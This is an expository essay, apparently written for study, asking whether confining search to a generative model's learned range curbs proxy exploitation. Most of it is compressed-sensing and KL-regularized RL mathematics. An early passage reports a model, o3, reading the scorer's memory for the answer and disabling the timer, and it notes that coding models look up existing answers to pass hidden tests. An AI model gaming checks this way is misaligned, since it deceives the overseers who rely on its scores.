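# Does Restricting an Optimizer to a Learned Manifold Limit Proxy Exploitation?

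## Proxies, generative models and restricted search

An optimizer searches for the candidate that scores highest on some measure. That measure is usually a *proxy* for the *true objective*, which is what the designer wants but is harder to measure. The designer chooses a proxy that tends to rise and fall with the true objective among ordinary candidates. *Proxy exploitation* occurs when the search raises the proxy by using errors in it, while the true objective stalls or falls. Researchers call this *reward hacking* when the proxy is a reward, as in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error to collect a numerical reward).

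One proposed remedy is to search only among outputs that a generative model, a network trained on examples to make new things like them, can produce. The hope is that most exploits look nothing like the examples.

In 1902, French health officials in Hanoi feared plague and paid a bounty for dead rats. City hall did not want thousands of carcasses, so it accepted tails. The historian Michael Vann told Gilbert (2018), in *Interview with Michael G. Vann*, that after about three months officials noticed live rats without tails outside the city, and then farms where people bred rats for the bounty. The true objective was a smaller rat population, but the proxy was the number of tails, which by the end included tails from farmed rats.

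Machine-learning systems can exploit a proxy just as bluntly. In a test described in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked OpenAI's model o3 to write a fast program for a graphics processor. The scoring code compared the program's output with a known correct answer and timed it. The program o3 wrote searched the scorer's memory for the answer, returned it, and disabled the synchronization that the timer relied on. The scorer therefore recorded a correct output in almost no time, although o3 had not written a fast program. Newer coding models still behave this way. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) found that nearly every model searched for the existing answer on hard repair tasks, where passing hidden tests is the proxy for a correct fix.

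Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, formally defined the idea. A policy is a rule by which a system chooses its actions or outputs. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies such that the first scores higher on the proxy and the second scores higher on the true reward. Otherwise, it is unhackable. This condition is very demanding because, over the set of all policies, including those that choose at random, it holds only if the proxy or the true reward is constant. Over a finite set of policies, however, non-trivial unhackable pairs of proxy and true reward always exist. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a more practical threshold, the true reward that some existing base policy earns. In its traffic example, self-driving cars that maximize average speed block the highway on-ramps, so highway traffic flows freely while the cars on the ramps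 stand still. This counts as hacking because it earns less true reward than ordinary human driving.

Restricting the set of policies can therefore help, but it matters a good deal which policies are removed. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that may clean any of three rooms, each worth one point to the owner, while the proxy counts only the attic. Cleaning the attic alone scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, but its true value is lower. If the robot must clean the attic, bedroom and kitchen in that order and can only decide when to stop, no remaining plan scores higher than another on the proxy but lower in true value, so the proxy is unhackable. Letting the robot choose only between the attic alone and the other two rooms together leaves fewer plans, yet the proxy still favors the worse one. Picking the right restriction was easy here because the true values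 were known. Using a generative model is an attempt to pick one without knowing those values, based on what real examples look like.

### Generative models and their range

In the simplest design, the model is a function G, the *generator*, which takes a list of numbers z, the *latent vector*, and returns an output G(z). The latent vector is usually much shorter than the output. In *Compressed Sensing using Generative Models*, Bora, Jalal and colleagues (2017) used one generator that turned 20 numbers into a 784-pixel handwritten digit and another that turned 100 numbers into a small colour image of a face, made up of 12,288 values. The *range* of G is the set of all outputs it can produce from the allowed latent vectors. Because 20 numbers can't control 784 pixels independently, the range contains only a very small fraction of the possible images, and nearly all the images outside it look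 like static.

Researchers often call the range a *learned manifold*. The name comes from the manifold hypothesis, which *Diagnosing and Fixing Manifold Overfitting in Deep Generative Models* (2022) describes as the idea that high-dimensional data lie on an unknown surface of lower dimension. A mathematical manifold looks like flat space when one zooms in far enough on any point, as the surface of a globe does, but the range of a real generator need not. Two distant latent vectors can yield the same image, so the surface can pass through itself, and the crossing never looks like a single flat sheet, however far one zooms in. The surface can also have creases, because many generators are built from units called ReLUs, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero, switching abruptly at zero. For these two reasons, both noted by Bora and colleagues, "manifold"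 is best taken as a loose description of the range.

During training, the generator receives random latent vectors, typically with every coordinate drawn from a standard normal distribution. Such a vector with k coordinates has a length close to √k. For k = 100, nearly every draw has a length between 8 and 12. This shell is the *typical region*. The generator also accepts a vector of length 50, but training did not directly constrain the output it returns there. Restricting a search to the shell is therefore a separate choice from restricting it to the generator's range.

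Random draws also make some outputs common and others rare. The model's *prior* is the set of probabilities it assigns to outputs before anyone considers a measurement or a score. Some models have a prior but no thin range. *Diagnosing and Fixing Manifold Overfitting in Deep Generative Models* notes that many popular designs spread their probability over the full space of outputs, which conflicts with the manifold hypothesis. A language model, which writes text one word or word fragment at a time, usually gives every possible next fragment a nonzero probability, so any string is possible, though most are extremely unlikely. For models like these, staying on the manifold can only mean staying where the prior is not too low.

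### Image reconstruction as proxy optimization

A scanner or camera does not always record a picture directly. It records measurements from which software must work the picture out. The standard model is

y = Ax* + noise,

where x* is the true image written as a list of n numbers, y is a list of m measurements, and the matrix A describes the instrument. In X-ray tomography, for example, the measurements are sums of unknown pixels. Often m is smaller than n.

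The software has no access to x*, but it can compute what the instrument would have recorded for a candidate x and compare that with y. The proxy is the squared misfit ‖Ax − y‖², where lower is better, and the true objective is closeness to x*. Bora and colleagues report the two separately, as measurement error and reconstruction error.

The gap between them can be large. With 100 measurements of a 784-pixel digit, an image can change in at least 684 independent directions without changing Ax. These changes form the *null space* of A. A program that minimizes only the misfit can add anything from the null space to its answer, including static, and still have zero misfit. Bora and colleagues instead searched over latent vectors, adjusting z in small steps to lower ‖AG(z) − y‖², and proved that under conditions on A the result is close to the best image in the range of G.

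This setting is informative because an experimenter can start from a known photograph, compute the measurements, hide the photograph and compare the answer with it afterwards. Both the proxy and the true objective can then be expressed as numbers. An essay or a piece of advice has no hidden original to compare against, and people can dispute its quality. Even with photographs, an output can score well and still look unrealistic. In *ReGuidance*, Karan, Shah and Chen (2025) cut a large box out of varied photographs and had leading methods fill the hole. Once the sides of the box exceeded about half those of the picture, the fillings became visibly unrealistic, although the outputs still agreed with the pixels outside the box.

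However, reconstruction is an easier problem than most reward optimization, because the measurement process is known. *Generative models for decision-making under distributional shift* (2026) states the usual assumption, which is a known probability of each observation given the unknown state. One can therefore calculate exactly which changes to the image leave the misfit unchanged. Although the misfit is an incomplete proxy, the true image scores well on it by construction, since its misfit is only the noise.

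A learned reward offers neither assurance. Developers train reward models on a finite set of human judgments, and *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes such models as accurate only within their training data. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) writes the reward as true utility plus an error term, and in that form the error can be large and negative on the best answer or large and positive on a terrible one. A hand-written rule has a similar problem when it covers only one aspect of quality. When He and colleagues rewarded an image generator for machine-readable text, standard training methods produced noisy, unrealistic pictures with legible signs. Success in reconstruction is therefore evidence about what a restriction can do when the score is accurate but incomplete, and weaker evidence about what it can do when the score is wrong.

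### One formula in two fields

The comparison goes beyond analogy. Suppose the noise in each measurement is normal with standard deviation s. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior p(x) by the likelihood, the probability of the observed measurements if x were the true image. The result is the posterior, the probability of each image once the measurements are in:

p(x given y) ∝ p(x) · exp(−‖Ax − y‖² / 2s²).

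The symbol ∝ means "equal up to a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one". An image needs both a reasonably high prior probability and a small misfit to have a high posterior probability.

In language models the corresponding method is KL-regularized reinforcement learning. The model before this training is the *base policy*, and base(x) is the probability it gives to a text x. Training looks for a new policy π that maximizes

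average reward under π − β · KL(π ‖ base).

The KL divergence is the average, over texts drawn from π, of log(π(x) / base(x)). It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π moves away; with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. The number β sets the price of moving. To find the optimum, let

q(x) = base(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where r(x) is the reward and Z is the constant that makes q sum to one. Substituting this into the objective turns it into β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ q). The first term does not depend on π. The second is at its best, zero, exactly when π equals q. The optimum is therefore q, the base policy reweighted by the exponential of the reward.

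In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret q as a posterior, with the base model as the prior and the reward as evidence. The formulas are identical if the reward is minus half the misfit and β is s².

| Image reconstruction | KL-regularized reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| prior p(x) | base policy base(x) |
| likelihood exp(−‖Ax − y‖² / 2s²) | reward factor exp(r(x)/β) |
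| noise variance s² | penalty weight β |
| posterior | optimal trained policy |

The algebra carries over more fully than the justification. The noise level s is a measurable property of the instrument, and if the prior also matches the population of real images, the posterior probabilities are correct. But no experiment determines β, and exp(r(x)/β) is not the probability of any observation. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, calls this term a "pseudo-likelihood" and derives the same optimum whether the reward comes from human preferences or automatic checks.

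He and colleagues point out that the relative probability of two outputs under the optimum is their ratio under the base policy times exp(Δr/β), where Δr is the difference in their rewards. If the base policy produces an exploit a million times less often than a good answer, but the exploit's reward is 2 points higher, then at β = 1 the exploit remains rare, with about 7 for every million good answers. At β = 0.1, it is 485 times as common as the good answer.

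The two fields also differ as the noise or the penalty goes to zero. In noiseless reconstruction, many images fit the data perfectly, and the choice among them still depends on the prior. By contrast, learned rewards seldom give two texts the same score. Korbak and colleagues show that without the KL term, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the top-scoring text, and the base model then has no influence on the result.

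Both formulas describe targets that practical algorithms only approximate, as Fan notes for language-model training. For images, *Efficient Approximate Posterior Sampling with Annealed Langevin Monte Carlo* (2025) observes that sampling from the posterior is hard when the images that best fit the measurements have little prior probability. This is also the case where the prior and the score disagree most. An experiment may therefore fail because of the algorithm rather than the restriction.

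### Ways of restricting the search

The hard version restricts the search to the range of G. Every candidate must equal G(z) for some allowed z, so an output outside the range is excluded however high it scores.

A penalty on low prior probability is softer, because improbable outputs remain available and a large enough score can outweigh the penalty. The KL term works this way, and so does a term that Bora and colleagues added to their search. They minimized ‖AG(z) − y‖² + λ‖z‖², because under a normal prior ‖z‖² is proportional to minus the log probability of z, up to a constant. In the Bayesian reading λ would equal s², but they chose it by trial, using 0.1 for digits and 0.001 for faces. Their method thus combines a hard limit with a penalty. Kwa and colleagues explain that in language models the penalty is meant to keep the policy where the reward's errors are small, but they prove that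 it can fail if extreme errors are common enough.

A designer can also limit which parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, may change. The optimizer might be allowed to change only a small part of a language model while the rest stays frozen. This limits how the model can change but does not directly limit any single output. Changing a few parameters can shift the probability of every text at once, so training only a few does not by itself guarantee a small KL divergence.

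Each of these restrictions can fail. The true answer may lie outside the range, in which case even a perfect search returns something else. The distance from the truth to the nearest available output is called the *representation error*. The prior may describe the wrong population (*prior misspecification*) and pull the answer towards what was common in the training examples. The range may also contain bad outputs that score well, and a search confined to the range can still find them.

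## How searching a generator's range filters out proxy error

The hard restriction is the easiest to analyse, because the program adjusts only the latent vector z and never edits pixels directly. Bora and colleagues used this procedure to reconstruct an image from measurements y:

1. Draw a random latent vector z.
2. Compute the image G(z).
3. Compute what the instrument would have recorded for that image, AG(z), and its misfit ‖AG(z) − y‖².
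4. Work out how the misfit changes with each coordinate of z, and move z a small step downhill.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, 1,000 times for digits and 500 times for faces.
6. Start again from a new random z, and at the end keep the result with the lowest misfit. The digit experiments used ten starts and the face experiments two.

The program needs restarts because the misfit, as a function of z, can have many local minima, and a single descent may stop in a poor one. It has to choose among the results by misfit because it has no access to the true image x*.

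Step 4 is where the filtering happens. By the chain rule, the gradient of the misfit with respect to z is

2 J(z)ᵀ Aᵀ(AG(z) − y).

The Jacobian J(z) lists how much each pixel changes when each latent coordinate changes. The factor Aᵀ(AG(z) − y) is a direction in the space of all images, and it includes any static that would help match y. Multiplying by J(z)ᵀ keeps only the part of that direction in which the generator's output can move, so static that G cannot produce contributes nothing to the step, even if adding it would reduce the misfit.

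The penalty λ‖z‖² adds 2λz to the gradient, so every step also shrinks z a little. Bora and colleagues got better reconstructions with it than without it, but it is crude because it is smallest at z = 0, not on the typical shell. *Weak Diffusion Priors Can Still Achieve Strong Inverse-Problem Performance* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) instead holds the length of z fixed at its typical value throughout the search, because free optimization can push z off the typical shell and make the reconstruction worse.

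Even on the shell, the search picks vectors that lower the misfit, whereas the generator was trained on random ones. Kabkab, Samangouei and Chellappa (2018), in *Task-Aware Compressed Sensing with Generative Adversarial Networks*, therefore ran the search during training and trained the generator on the vectors it found. This consistently lowered the reconstruction error across different numbers of measurements.

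### The recovery guarantee

A low misfit says little about the image if two very different outputs would have produced the same measurements. Bora and colleagues turned this into a condition on the matrix A and a set S of images, which they call the set-restricted eigenvalue condition. For some γ > 0 and δ ≥ 0, every pair of images x₁ and x₂ in S must satisfy

‖A(x₁ − x₂)‖ ≥ γ‖x₁ − x₂‖ − δ.

In words, if two images in the set differ substantially, their measurements must too. The slack δ allows for differences too small to matter. When S is the range of G and δ is zero, no two different outputs of G can differ by a vector in the null space of A, although the null space is as large as before.

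The main theorem concerns generators built from ReLU units in d layers. Suppose the entries of A are independent normal random numbers, scaled so that A roughly preserves lengths, and the number of measurements m is at least of order kd log n. Let e be the noise and ẑ the latent vector that the search returns. Then, except with a probability that shrinks exponentially as m grows,

‖G(ẑ) − x*‖ ≤ 6 · min ‖G(z) − x*‖ + 3‖e‖ + 2ε,

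where the minimum is over all z. The first term is six times the representation error, the second is three times the length of the noise vector, and the third is for imperfect optimization. The number ε is the gap between the final value of ‖AG(z) − y‖ and the lowest value possible within the range. A user can bound it without knowing the true image, because the lowest value cannot be negative and so ε cannot exceed the final value itself.

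The proof is short once the condition holds. Let x̄ be the output closest to x*, at distance R, and let x̂ = G(ẑ).

- A random matrix of this kind very rarely more than doubles the length of a fixed vector. So ‖Ax̄ − y‖ is at most 2R + ‖e‖.
- The search does at most ε worse than the best output in the range, so ‖Ax̂ − y‖ is at most 2R + ‖e‖ + ε.
- Both sets of measurements are close to y, so they are close to each other: ‖A(x̂ − x̄)‖ is at most 4R + 2‖e‖ + ε.
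- The condition, with δ = 0, turns this into a statement about the images: ‖x̂ − x̄‖ is at most (4R + 2‖e‖ + ε)/γ.
- Adding the distance R from x̄ to x* gives a total of at most (4/γ + 1)R + (2‖e‖ + ε)/γ.

With γ = 0.8 this is 6R + 2.5‖e‖ + 1.25ε, and the theorem rounds the last two coefficients up.

The required number of measurements, m, depends on how many flat pieces make up the range. Each ReLU unit in the first layer switches on or off across a flat boundary in latent space. A layer of c units therefore cuts the k-dimensional latent space into at most about c^k regions, and d layers cut it into at most about c^(kd). G is linear inside each region, so its outputs form a flat piece of at most k dimensions. The chance that a random matrix badly shrinks distances within one piece falls exponentially with m. To make this unlikely on any piece, m must grow with the logarithm of the number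 of pieces, which is at most about kd log c.

A second theorem replaces the ReLU assumption with a limit L on how much the generator can stretch distances, and needs roughly k log L measurements. Kamath, Karmalkar and Price (2019), in *Lower Bounds for Compressed Sensing with Generative Models*, proved that some generators require about that many, whatever the reconstruction method. *Information-Theoretic Lower Bounds for Compressive Sensing with Generative Models* (2019) reached the same conclusion by a different method, and found that the count for layered networks is tight or nearly tight. Particular generators can still need far fewer. For the digit generator, with k = 20, three layers and n = 784, kd log n is about 400 even if its unspecified constant is one, but 25 measurements gave useful results in practice.

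The guarantee requires suitable random measurements. In super-resolution, which restores a sharp picture from a coarse one, each measurement is the average of a small block of pixels. Two faces that differ only in detail finer than the blocks have the same averages, so the condition may fail. Bora and colleagues acknowledge this, although their method still produced sharp digits and faces from such averages. A missing rectangle in a photograph raises the same problem, since two plausible pictures can agree everywhere outside the rectangle. In both cases, searching the range can return a realistic picture that fits the data perfectly but is wrong.

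It also matters that the generator was trained only on real images, before anyone chose the measurements. If the optimizer can reshape the generator's range to suit the proxy, the range no longer protects against the proxy's errors. Wu, Rosca and Lillicrap (2019), in *Deep Compressed Sensing*, trained the generator and the search together so that a few gradient steps would be enough. They warn that a generator trained only to lower the misfit can exploit the null space of A and produce outputs with no useful information. They therefore added a training term, computed on both real and generated images, that penalizes the generator when the distance between two images differs from the distance between their measurements. With this term, three to five gradient steps were enough to improve on the earlier method.

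### The experiments of 2017

Bora and colleagues compared their method with Lasso, a standard technique that looks for an image with few nonzero values by penalizing the sum of their absolute values. Lasso suits handwritten digits, which are mostly black background. For faces, they applied it to the coefficients of a cosine or wavelet transform, because photographs have few nonzero values only after such a transform. None of the test images were in the generator's training data.

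On digits, searching the generator's latent space with 25 random measurements of the 784 pixels was as accurate as Lasso with 400. On faces, it produced reasonable likenesses from 500 measurements of 12,288 values, while Lasso's pictures were quite blurry. The advantage did not last as measurements were added, because real images lie outside the generator's range and the search cannot reproduce them exactly, however many measurements it has.

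To find where the remaining error came from, they drew a random latent vector and tried to recover the image it generated. The representation error was zero because the image came from the generator, and a few measurements gave almost perfect recovery. So the search could find good latent vectors, at least for images inside the range. They then gave the method every pixel of real test images, which left only the error due to the range and the search. The squared error per pixel was 0.005 for digits and 0.020 for faces, compared with about 0.009 using 100 measurements of a digit and about 0.028 using 500 measurements of a face. More than half the error was present even with complete data.

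These comparisons used very little noise. For digits, the noise vector had a typical length of 0.1, so the results mainly show that searching the range can recover information missing from the measurements. A separate test fixed the number of measurements at the point where the two methods did equally well, 500 for digits and 2,500 for faces, and then increased the noise. Latent search tolerated the increase better than Lasso. However, neither method was retuned as the noise grew, and the best penalty for either would normally depend on the noise level.

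### A linear example

In a simpler case, we can calculate exactly how much noise the restriction removes. Let A be the identity, so the instrument records every pixel, and let y = x* + e, where the noise e is independent across the n = 784 pixels and has variance s² = 0.01 in each. Suppose the range is a flat surface of k = 20 dimensions through the origin.

An unrestricted program can reach a misfit of zero by returning y itself, but that output keeps all the noise, so its expected squared error is 784 × 0.01 = 7.84.

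The restricted program returns the point of the surface nearest to y. Write P for the projection onto the surface, the operation that finds this nearest point. The result is Py = Px* + Pe, so its error is Pe − (x* − Px*). The first part lies along the surface and the second is perpendicular to it, and by Pythagoras

squared error = ‖Pe‖² + ‖x* − Px*‖².

The first term is the noise that remains after the restriction, and the second is the squared representation error. Random noise is spread evenly over all 784 perpendicular directions, and only 20 of them lie in the surface, so on average ‖Pe‖² = 20 × 0.01 = 0.20. The restriction removes about 97% of the noise energy, leaving a fraction k/n.

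If the true image lies on the surface, the squared error therefore falls from 7.84 to 0.20. Real digits do not lie exactly on a real generator's range. At the measured 0.005 per pixel, the squared representation error is 784 × 0.005 = 3.92, which brings the total to 4.12. That total is still below 7.84, but most of it now comes from restricting the search to the generator's range.

The restriction removes (n − k)s² of noise on average but adds 3.92 of error. These are equal when s² = 3.92/764, or about 0.0051. Below that value, the unrestricted program is more accurate even though it fits all the noise.

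| Error in the measurements | Unrestricted squared error | Restricted squared error |
|---|---|---|
| random, variance 0.01 per pixel | 7.84 | 4.12 |
| random, variance 0.0051 per pixel | about 4.0 | about 4.0 |
| random, variance 0.001 per pixel | 0.78 | 3.94 |
| total energy 7.84, entirely along the surface | 7.84 | 11.76 |

The same comparison applies to each direction separately. Adding a dimension to the surface lets in s² of noise and recovers whatever the true images contain in that direction, so it helps if the images vary more than the noise there. *Tunable Latent Generative Priors for Compressed Sensing and Inverse Problems* (Gunn, Cocola and colleagues, 2026) derives a rule of this kind for linear generators. Directions in which the generator's output varies more than the noise improve the reconstruction, while weaker directions can overfit the noise. The best k therefore depends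 on the noise as well as the images, and is smaller when the instrument is noisier.

In the last row of the table, the error has the same total energy as in the first, but all of it points along the surface, so Pe = e and the restriction removes none of it. The restricted program still has the full representation error, so it does worse than an unrestricted one. In general, if the error makes an angle θ with the surface, a fraction cos²θ of its energy survives. For random noise this fraction averages k/n, here about 0.026, but for a systematic error it can be anything from zero to one.

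A generator trained on handwritten digits has a curved range that includes both 3s and 8s. Suppose a camera fault adds the faint strokes that turn a 3 into an 8. A search of the range can then match the faulty picture and return a clean 8, although the same search would remove static with far more energy than those strokes. The protection depends on the direction of the proxy's error relative to the range, so a designer cannot tell from the error's size alone whether the restriction will help.

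### Noise and neural generators

The range of a neural generator is bent and creased, so the linear calculation does not apply directly. In *Rate-Optimal Denoising with Deep Neural Networks*, Heckel, Huang and colleagues (2018) asked whether the factor k/n still holds. They first studied an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into k numbers and expands them again. Under conditions on its size and on how much it can amplify its input, they proved that it passes on only a fraction of order k/n of pure random noise, up to a logarithmic factor. The argument resembles the count of flat pieces above. The possible outputs lie on many k-dimensional surfaces, each of which captures little of the noise, and there are too few surfaces for any one to capture much more.

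Their main theorem shows that a slightly modified latent search reaches a squared error of order ks², up to factors that depend on the number and width of the layers. It assumes that the true image is in the range of a ReLU generator with random weights, in which each layer is sufficiently wider than the one before. Before each step, the modified search compares the misfit at z and −z and moves to the point where it is lower, because the misfit can have a false minimum almost opposite the true latent vector. Bora and colleagues instead had to assume that the search ends near the best output, since no efficient method can guarantee this for every generator.

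Trained generators do not have random weights, so Heckel and colleagues tested two that had learned handwritten digits, one with k = 10 and one with k = 20. For both, the squared error grew in proportion to the noise energy. The smaller model had the larger error without noise because it represented the digits less well, but its error grew only about half as fast. This matches the linear example, where the total error is a fixed representation error plus a noise term proportional to k.

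The theorem of Bora and colleagues describes the same search but contains no factor of k/n because, as Heckel and colleagues point out, it holds for any noise, including noise chosen to do the most damage. Its noise term must therefore cover an error that lies along the range, which the search does not reduce at all. In the linear example, where γ = 1 and δ = 0, the proof above bounds the distance from the true image by 5√3.92 + 2√7.84, or about 15.5, while random noise produces a distance of about 2.0. The bound is valid for malicious or systematic error, but it cannot show that searching the range removes noise. The k/n result shows this, but only for noise that is random and unrelated to the range.

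Heckel and colleagues expect the same behaviour when there are fewer measurements than pixels. They outline, without a full proof, an extension in which m random measurements replace the n pixels and the fraction of the noise that remains is of order k/m.

### Guarantees for diffusion models

Most image generators are now diffusion models, which start from random noise and repeatedly denoise it into a picture. In the standard design, the starting noise has as many values as the picture. Treating this noise as the latent vector gives k = n, so the argument from dimension implies no noise reduction. Jia and colleagues ran latent search on such generators, using only a few denoising steps, and had to deal with overfitting to measurement noise. A generator trained on bedrooms could reproduce faces when the measurements were informative enough, so its range cannot have excluded much.

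To limit overfitting, they kept some measurements out of the search and used them to decide when to stop. They returned the latest image among those with the lowest held-out misfits. This works when the noise in the held-out measurements is independent of the noise in the rest, because fitting the noise in one set then does not improve the fit to the other. It would not detect a fault that all the measurements share.

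For diffusion models, then, the protection has to come mainly from the prior rather than the range. *A Recovery Theory for Diffusion Priors* (Leong and Traonmilin, 2025) shows that when the training data lie on certain kinds of low-dimensional set, the denoiser approximately projects onto that set, as in the older approach, and the approximation improves as the denoiser's noise level falls. The paper's algorithm alternates between this projection and a correction towards the measurements. It converges to the true signal if A nearly preserves distances within the set, a condition related to, but stricter than, the one Bora and colleagues used. In one test, it recovered signals of 64 numbers from 20 measurements when each signal lay in one of eight five-dimensional subspaces. The analysis assumes a correct prior and noiseless measurements, so it does not establish how much measurement noise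 would remain in the recovered signal.

Another line of work draws samples from the posterior, which is close to the best that any method can do. If some algorithm gets within distance r of the truth with probability 1 − p, posterior sampling gets within 2r with probability at least 1 − 2p. But posterior sampling can be computationally hard. *Posterior Sampling by Combining Diffusion Models with Annealed Langevin Dynamics* (Xun, Gupta and Price, 2025) gives an example in which each signal consists of a string of bits and a scrambled version of it. The scrambling is easy to do but very hard to undo. A diffusion model can easily generate such pairs, but if the instrument records only the scrambled half, sampling from the posterior requires undoing the scrambling.

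The algorithm avoids this problem by starting from a rough reconstruction, which a simpler method such as Lasso might supply. If the prior is log-concave (roughly, has a single smooth peak) within a large enough neighbourhood of the truth, and the diffusion model is accurate enough, the algorithm gets within twice the best achievable error in a reasonable number of steps. The result does not cover rough reconstructions that fall outside that neighbourhood.

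*Diffusion Models are Provably Efficient Priors for Sparse Recovery* (Lee, Xu and Chi, 2026) contains the closest counterpart to the k/n result. It studies signals of n numbers, only k of them nonzero, measured with independent normal noise of standard deviation s. The diffusion model has learned a prior under which each number is either zero or drawn from a normal distribution. The algorithm starts from a heavily blurred version of this prior and gradually sharpens it. At each step it moves towards signals that are more probable under the prior and fit the measurements better, and adds a little randomness. With a number of random measurements proportional to k, up to logarithmic factors, it reaches an error of about s√k. The squared error is about ks², the same as for projection onto a k-dimensional surface, even though the diffusion model can produce signals with any number of nonzero values.

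The true signal need not be typical of the prior, and it can have more or fewer nonzero values than expected under the prior. However, those values must clearly exceed the noise, and the learned model must be accurate near the signals that the algorithm visits. As in the theorem of Heckel and colleagues, the noise is random and independent of the signal, so the result gives no comparable protection against an error that resembles a signal with high probability under the prior. The running time is polynomial, but the proven number of steps grows with the sixth power of n, and that factor alone is about 2 × 10¹⁷ for a signal of 784 numbers.

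## When the true answer lies outside the range

When Bora and colleagues gave their method every pixel of a real test image, more than half the error remained. The remaining error is only an upper bound on the representation error, because a better search might have found a closer output. They treated it as an estimate of the representation error by assuming the search works as well on real images as on generated ones.

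On digits, the accuracy of the method restricted to the range stopped improving after 100 measurements. Lasso, which can return any image, kept improving and was more accurate beyond 500 measurements of the 784 pixels. On faces, Lasso was more accurate beyond 5,000 measurements of the 12,288 values.

Extra measurements only help the program choose among outputs in the range. Dhar, Grover and Ermon (2018), in *Modeling Sparse Deviations for Compressed Sensing using Generative Models*, point out that the error therefore cannot reach zero even when there are at least as many measurements as pixels. A better instrument reduces the noise but leaves the representation error unchanged.

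With enough measurements, the user can at least detect that the true answer lies outside the range. The random matrices in these tests roughly preserve lengths, so a digit whose squared distance from the range is 3.92, as in the linear example, leaves a squared misfit of about that size, while the squared length of the noise is only about 0.01. If the search worked properly, a misfit hundreds of times larger than the noise means that no output of G explains the data. With very few measurements, the misfit can be small even when the true answer is outside the range, because some wrong output may match them all.

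### What a larger set costs

The obvious remedy is to search a larger set S′ that contains the range S. The representation error R cannot rise, because the closest image to the truth in S′ is at least as close as the closest one in S. The lowest possible misfit cannot rise either, but part of any drop may come from fitting the noise in y. S′ also contains every bad output in S that fits the measurements, and it may add more.

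The recovery guarantee has the same trade-off. Its bound, (4/γ + 1)R + (2‖e‖ + ε)/γ, shrinks as R falls. But γ limits how much A may shrink the difference between any two images in the set. Enlarging the set adds more pairs, so the best available γ can only fall or stay the same, and a smaller γ magnifies both R and the noise. If S′ contains every image, R is zero, but with fewer measurements than pixels, two images in S′ can differ by a vector in the null space of A. No positive γ works in that case, so the guarantee no longer applies. In the linear example, each added dimension increased the squared error from random noise by s².

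### Sparse deviations

Dhar and colleagues let the answer differ from the range in a few places. Their output is G(z) + v, where v is a correction with few nonzero values, and they minimize

‖v‖₁ + λ‖A(G(z) + v) − y‖².

The first term is the sum of the absolute values of v, which favors changing few pixels. If G could produce only a black image, the method would reduce to Lasso. The number of measurements it needs grows roughly with k + l, where l is the number of pixels allowed to deviate, ignoring logarithmic factors and the depth of the network.

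On handwritten digits, and on characters from 50 alphabets, the error of the version with deviations kept falling as measurements increased, while the error of plain latent search levelled off. In a harder test, a generator trained on the digits had to reconstruct the characters. With 100 measurements, every method did badly, and plain latent search kept returning images that looked like digits. With 200, the version with deviations adapted noticeably better to the new characters.

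The correction v can also fit noise, because as λ grows, the objective approaches an exact match to y, including its noise. Dhar and colleagues tested only one noise level, so their results do not show how quickly the corrections absorb noise as it increases. In *Compressible Latent-Space Invertible Networks for Generative Model-Constrained Image Reconstruction*, Kelkar, Bhadra and Anastasio (2020) also point out that the difference between two realistic images is seldom sparse, and that it may be hard to find a linear transform that makes it so. On faces, where Dhar and colleagues made the correction sparse in a wavelet transform, their method did about as well as plain latent search when there were few measurements and matched Lasso when there were many.

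### Adapting the generator to one image

Abu Hussein, Tirer and Giryes (2019), in *Image-Adaptive GAN based Reconstruction*, change the generator itself. Its parameters θ become variables alongside z, and the program minimizes

‖y − AG_θ(z)‖²

over both. It first runs the ordinary search with the trained parameters, and then adjusts z and θ together in small steps, stopping early. The generator only has to represent this one image, so it does not matter if the changes make it worse at producing others.

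Accuracy here is peak signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels (dB). A gain of 10 dB cuts mean squared error tenfold, and a gain of 3 dB cuts it by about half. One test reconstructed 128 × 128 face images from noisy measurements, using 30% or 50% of the full number of measurements. Going from 30% to 50% raised plain latent search only from 20.12 to 20.32 dB, so it had almost stopped improving, while the adapted generator rose from 25.50 to 27.59 dB. At 50%, the adapted generator's squared error was less than a fifth of that of plain search.

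Much of this gain may come from the added flexibility rather than from what the generator had learned about faces. A network with no prior training, fitted to the same measurements, reached 25.96 dB at 30%, slightly better than the adapted generator, and 27.21 dB at 50%, slightly worse. But the adapted generator was clearly better on a measure of perceptual similarity. It also worked on faces shifted vertically by a few pixels, which the original range could hardly represent. When enlarging these faces fourfold, plain search reached 19.18 dB and the adapted generator 26.73 dB.

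Overfitting did return. In the noisy tests, Abu Hussein and colleagues ran only half as many joint steps to keep the generator from fitting the noise. With nearly complete, noiseless measurements, the small steps and early stopping left a small error that further fitting could have removed. *Deep Internal Learning* (2023), a review of methods that learn from a single input, suggests adjusting only some of the parameters. This might reduce the need for early stopping, but it could limit the result on images very different from the training data.

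A cheaper correction leaves the generator alone and edits its output x̂ once, replacing it with

x̂ + Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹(y − Ax̂).

The new image is the closest one to x̂ that fits the measurements exactly. When there is no noise, this removes all the error that the instrument can detect but leaves the error in the null space. If the measurements are noisy, it copies the noise into the image and may amplify it. In a noiseless test of fourfold enlargement, it raised the score of plain latent search from 20.51 to 26.44 dB. Bicubic interpolation, which uses no generator, reached 26.50 dB.

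### Optimizing intermediate layers

Abu Hussein and colleagues also proved a limited result about adjusting the first layer's weights together with z. This lets the k₁ outputs of that layer's linear step take any values, so the representation error cannot increase, but the guarantee needs a number of measurements proportional to k₁ instead of k. Repeating the step at later, wider layers eventually requires about as many measurements as pixels, at which point no prior is needed.

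Daras, Dean and colleagues (2021), in *Intermediate Layer Optimization for Inverse Problems using Deep Generative Models*, adjust the values inside the network directly and limit how far they may move. They split the generator into two parts, so that G(z) = G₂(G₁(z)), and proceed as follows:

1. Search over z as usual and compute the intermediate vector G₁(z).
2. Minimize the misfit over intermediate vectors w, with G₂(w) as the image, allowing only a small total absolute change from G₁(z).
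3. Find the z whose G₁(z) is closest to the result, and repeat from there.

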